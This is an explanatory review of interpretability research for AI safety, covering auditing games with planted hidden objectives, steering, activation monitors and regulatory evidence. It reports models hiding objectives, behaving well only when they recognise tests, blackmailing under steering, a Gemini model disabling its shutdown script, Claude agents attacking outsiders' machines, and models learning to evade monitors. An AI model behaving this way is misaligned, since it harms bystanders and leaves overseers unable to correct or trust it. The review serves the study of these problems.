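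On the narrower task of detecting misuse of biology, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this advantage doesn't reliably hold against an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to. They also point out that earlier successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, each come from a single example, and that the baselines varied in quality.

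For steering, Smith and colleagues cite negative results from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors. A language model judges whether a steered answer contains the intended concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. An answer gets an overall score of 0 if it fails completely on any of the three. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every method that changes activations, and SAEs weren't competitive. *AxBench* took its concepts from the labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a matching latent. But a latent that responds to a concept may have little effect on the output.

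All these comparisons start from a concept that somebody has already named, so they don't test what SAEs do best, which is discovery.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested discovery more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model, like the target in the later audit with natural language autoencoders, to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal this aim. Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three found the hidden objective, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

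The game showed that auditors can find a planted objective, but not that they need interpretability to do it. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so access to either could explain why they did better than the fourth. In the later audit, natural language autoencoders gave no benefit once agents could search the training documents. SAEs would be more useful to an auditor who has the weights but not the data, or to one investigating an objective that no document describes.

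### Audits before release

The clearest practical success needed access to a model's internals, but not a decomposition of them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

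More realistic tests might have revealed the same behaviour, but it is hard to write ones that a capable model can't recognise, so steering had a real advantage. But the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although researchers had hoped they would provide cleaner directions for concepts.

The 8% figure is also hard to interpret. Some vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead to any blackmail, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still be reacting to it. Changing activations can also cause misbehaviour as a side effect. One control is to add random vectors of the same length and check whether misbehaviour rises as much.

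During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders also revealed evaluation awareness that the model had not put into words, so reading its outputs could not have uncovered it, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*. In January 2026, Anthropic announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* a test of its audits on models trained to sabotage the company. According to the post's title, auditing "can catch an overt saboteur". Examining a model's internals should matter more for a covert saboteur, whose outputs give auditors less evidence.

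Sometimes a simple method is enough. Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Without examining any activations, the team stated in the prompt that shutting down came first, and the model then always complied.

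### Explaining incidents after the fact

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other cases as serious as the four. It didn't need interpretability because it examined what the models had written and done.

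Explaining an incident is harder. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its intended target, tried eight times to leave the task, and then attacked a stranger's machine. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that only 1% of the model's blocks of reasoning considered that the machine might belong to an outsider. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it called the machine a target built for the exercise 79% of the time and a real machine that was part of the exercise 21% of the time.

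This textual evidence shows that the model rarely wrote about the possibility of harming an outsider, but it doesn't show whether the model represented that possibility without writing it down. The model's later answers are even weaker evidence, because a model may describe its earlier behaviour wrongly.

The distinction matters for Anthropic's diagnosis. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Reading a model's reasoning can show that an argument is bad, but not whether it led to the attack or merely justified a choice the model had already made. To test this, researchers could strengthen a direction for "this is a real company" just before the attack and see whether the model stops. They could also resample the reasoning, as Macar and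 colleagues did in their blackmail experiments. Resampling requires no access to activations.

### A change of aim at Google DeepMind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the most ambitious practical target in an April 2025 essay. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That deadline is a few weeks away, and the published evidence is still far short of the target. In the audit with natural language autoencoders, for example, most attempts to explain the hidden motive without the training data failed.

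Google DeepMind's December 2025 essay argues for a different way of choosing research. The team had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, its own and others', and most existing methods worked poorly on agents and long chains of thought. The team now starts from a goal for making advanced AI safe, then looks for a proxy task, meaning one that researchers can measure on today's models and where success would count as progress towards that goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, for example, researchers might plant one in a current model and ask colleagues to discover it, as in the auditing game.

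Researchers should try the simplest methods on such a task first, including prompting and reading the model's reasoning. The team says this approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and thinks the name matters less than the result. In one such task, from a project the team supervised, every example in a training set contained a misleading cue. The researchers had to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data, which excluded the simplest solution of writing better data. They succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

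The team also allows for research driven by curiosity, but recommends exploring for a limited time, ideally two weeks, and then testing the idea on something outside interpretability. For example, finding that adding a vector makes the model blackmail people more often is stronger evidence than finding that a latent seems to represent evaluation awareness.

Lindsey finds objective tasks useful at the end of a project but not much help during it. One group he supervised spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before it found a direction in activation space associated with the model's usual persona. Only then could the group ask whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to jailbreak. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that starting from a task might have led nowhere here. It suggests that Lindsey is able to explore because he has unusual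 judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. This concedes much of the objection about basic science, although it would leave such work mostly to people inside a few companies.

### Two replies, and doubts about the whole programme

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the original aim of understanding networks fully. Gao is first author of OpenAI's papers on GPT-4's SAE and on weight-sparse transformers, but he was writing for himself, not his team. He argues that a scheming model and one that is not scheming may behave alike, and that looking at the mechanism could tell them apart. He also argues that understanding why a safety method works should help researchers judge whether it will keep working on very different future systems.

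Gao also rejects the idea that only practical tasks provide feedback. Researchers can replace activations with the values an explanation predicts and see whether the model performs worse, or apply strict tests such as causal scrubbing to a circuit. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests he knows of, so there is plenty of room to measure progress.

As evidence of progress, he compares the indirect-object circuit, which consists of over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, with circuits for similar behaviours in a weight-sparse model, which can have half a dozen channels and neurons. He also tests the weight-sparse model's circuits more strictly, using averages over all the training text. But he acknowledges that he is comparing a model built to be simple with one that wasn't. He hopes the same approach will produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's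 2018 model.

One commenter on Gao's post doubts that the aim is coherent. To answer even one question about a network with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer, which would require knowing all of its detail. If the aim is only a more reliable answer, the ambitious approach starts to look like the pragmatic one. A second commenter sees a lasting difference between the two. Once developers train a model against a signal from its activations, the model may learn to hide what the signal detects. Deeper understanding might withstand such training better and help developers correct the cause.

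Goodfire's evidence that most neurons are understandable could make the ambitious aim look more realistic. But testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether this holds for commercial models with secret architectures.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt the whole bottom-up programme. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems whose behaviour people can't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working from the top down, by studying patterns spread across many neurons and using those patterns to change the model's behaviour.

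Their argument would help explain why progress on full decomposition has been so slow. It is weaker against probes and steering vectors, which are close to what they recommend. These critics and Google DeepMind's interpretability team now agree more with each other about which tools to use than either does with Gao.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, the one most closely associated with full decomposition, announced that it had changed direction too (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to aim mainly at decomposing models into understandable parts and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its practical priorities are to monitor misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.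 It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

Lindsey gives the recent incidents as one reason. Another is that reading a model's reasoning may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

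If this continues, the baseline in the practical test will get weaker. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted being shut down in 2025, but it might not be enough for a model that works out the same decision internally. A method that loses to simple ones today could therefore become the best available without improving. Researchers have to repeat practical comparisons on new models, because an old negative result may not hold for them.

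The announcement is good evidence of what Anthropic considers urgent, but weaker evidence about whether full decomposition is possible, since a company can drop a promising long-term project to free its staff for other work.

### Testing the pragmatic argument

Google DeepMind's case rests on several premises:

1. Research should help make advanced AI safe, and should pay off within about ten years.
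2. Researchers who don't measure themselves against objective tasks easily fool themselves.
3. Partial understanding is often enough to be useful.
4. Success on a good proxy task predicts success on the real problem in future models.
5. An additional researcher is more likely to help through such tasks than through full reverse engineering.

The first is a choice of goal, and someone who only wants to know how networks work can reject it. The team replies that such a person should still test ideas by making predictions that could fail.

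Work on SAEs is good evidence for the second premise. During 2024, the DeepMind team improved its SAEs' reconstruction scores but learned little about whether the SAEs were useful. It then learned far more from a few practical tasks. But Gao's strict tests of circuits could also expose self-deception, so the premise supports requiring objective tests in general, not only practical ones.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports the third premise, at least for finding a problem. The fifth premise is a judgement about how to divide effort, and the team calls reverse engineering one of several bets it can't rule out.

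The fourth premise is the weakest, and the team warns about it too. A lie detector that only works when a model thinks "I should lie now" would pass a test made of such cases but miss a model that lies more carefully.

The hardest demand on interpretability is to show that a model has no harmful mechanism at all. The pragmatic approach would plant such mechanisms in test models and count how many the auditors find. If they find all 30, the true miss rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would require them to find about 300 without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to mechanisms like the planted ones.

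This matters a great deal when an audit finds nothing. Suppose one model in 20 has a harmful mechanism, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 90% of such mechanisms, a clean result lowers the risk from 5% to about 0.5%. If real mechanisms are so unlike the planted ones that it catches only 10%, the risk falls only to about 4.5%. The auditor can't tell which detection rate applies to real mechanisms from tests on planted examples, however many are used.

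Partial coverage of a model's concepts has a similar limit. In his introduction to a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin says that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps. Monitoring for longer will catch most of what was missed at first if the misses are random, but it won't help with the other 10% of concepts if the method never detects them. Absorption in SAEs causes this second kind of gap.

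Full reverse engineering could in principle show that a model is safe, but it is nowhere near doing so. In a debate with Lucius Bushnaq, the sceptic Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that auditing a model for deception was out of reach and that enumerative safety was poorly specified (*Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*). Current explanations score zero on Gao's strictest tests, even for narrow behaviours. The pragmatic argument is therefore convincing as advice on which methods to use and how to find problems, but it does not justify concluding that a model is safe when those methods find nothing.

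### Evidence that an auditor could accept

Regulators can use evidence that a problem exists much more easily than evidence that none does. If researchers find a vector that leads a model to blackmail, they can hand over the vector, the prompts and the transcripts, and somebody else can repeat the experiment with random vectors as a control. The regulator doesn't have to accept any theory of features. A written description of an activation, or a label for a latent, shouldn't count as evidence by itself, because either can score well and still be wrong.

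A developer might also offer a monitor that reads activations while the model is in use. Regulated industries are interested in such monitoring too. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents a method from two quantitative analysts at the bank Barclays. An auditor would need to know how many alarms such a monitor raises in practice, in addition to how well it ranks examples. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only 9% of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if people review every alarm, but not if the system blocks users automatically.

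When an audit finds nothing, the auditor should ask how often the same procedure finds problems that someone else planted, including in models trained to hide them. The developer shouldn't choose the test cases, and it should disclose whether it trained the model against the monitor. If it did, the monitor may flag nothing only because the model has learned to avoid setting it off.

Outsiders can check little of this without access to the model. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's arguments on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed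 that the risk was low. Reviewers who have only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they can't rerun a steering experiment or plant a test case.

METR expects different terms for its future work with Anthropic, after the company announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. Mathur (2026) reports in *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone* that Amodei now proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies, along with mandatory tests and audits that would let governments block a model. Embedded evaluators could run interpretability tools directly on the weights, but they would still need permission to publish results the company disliked and enough computing power to repeat its experiments.
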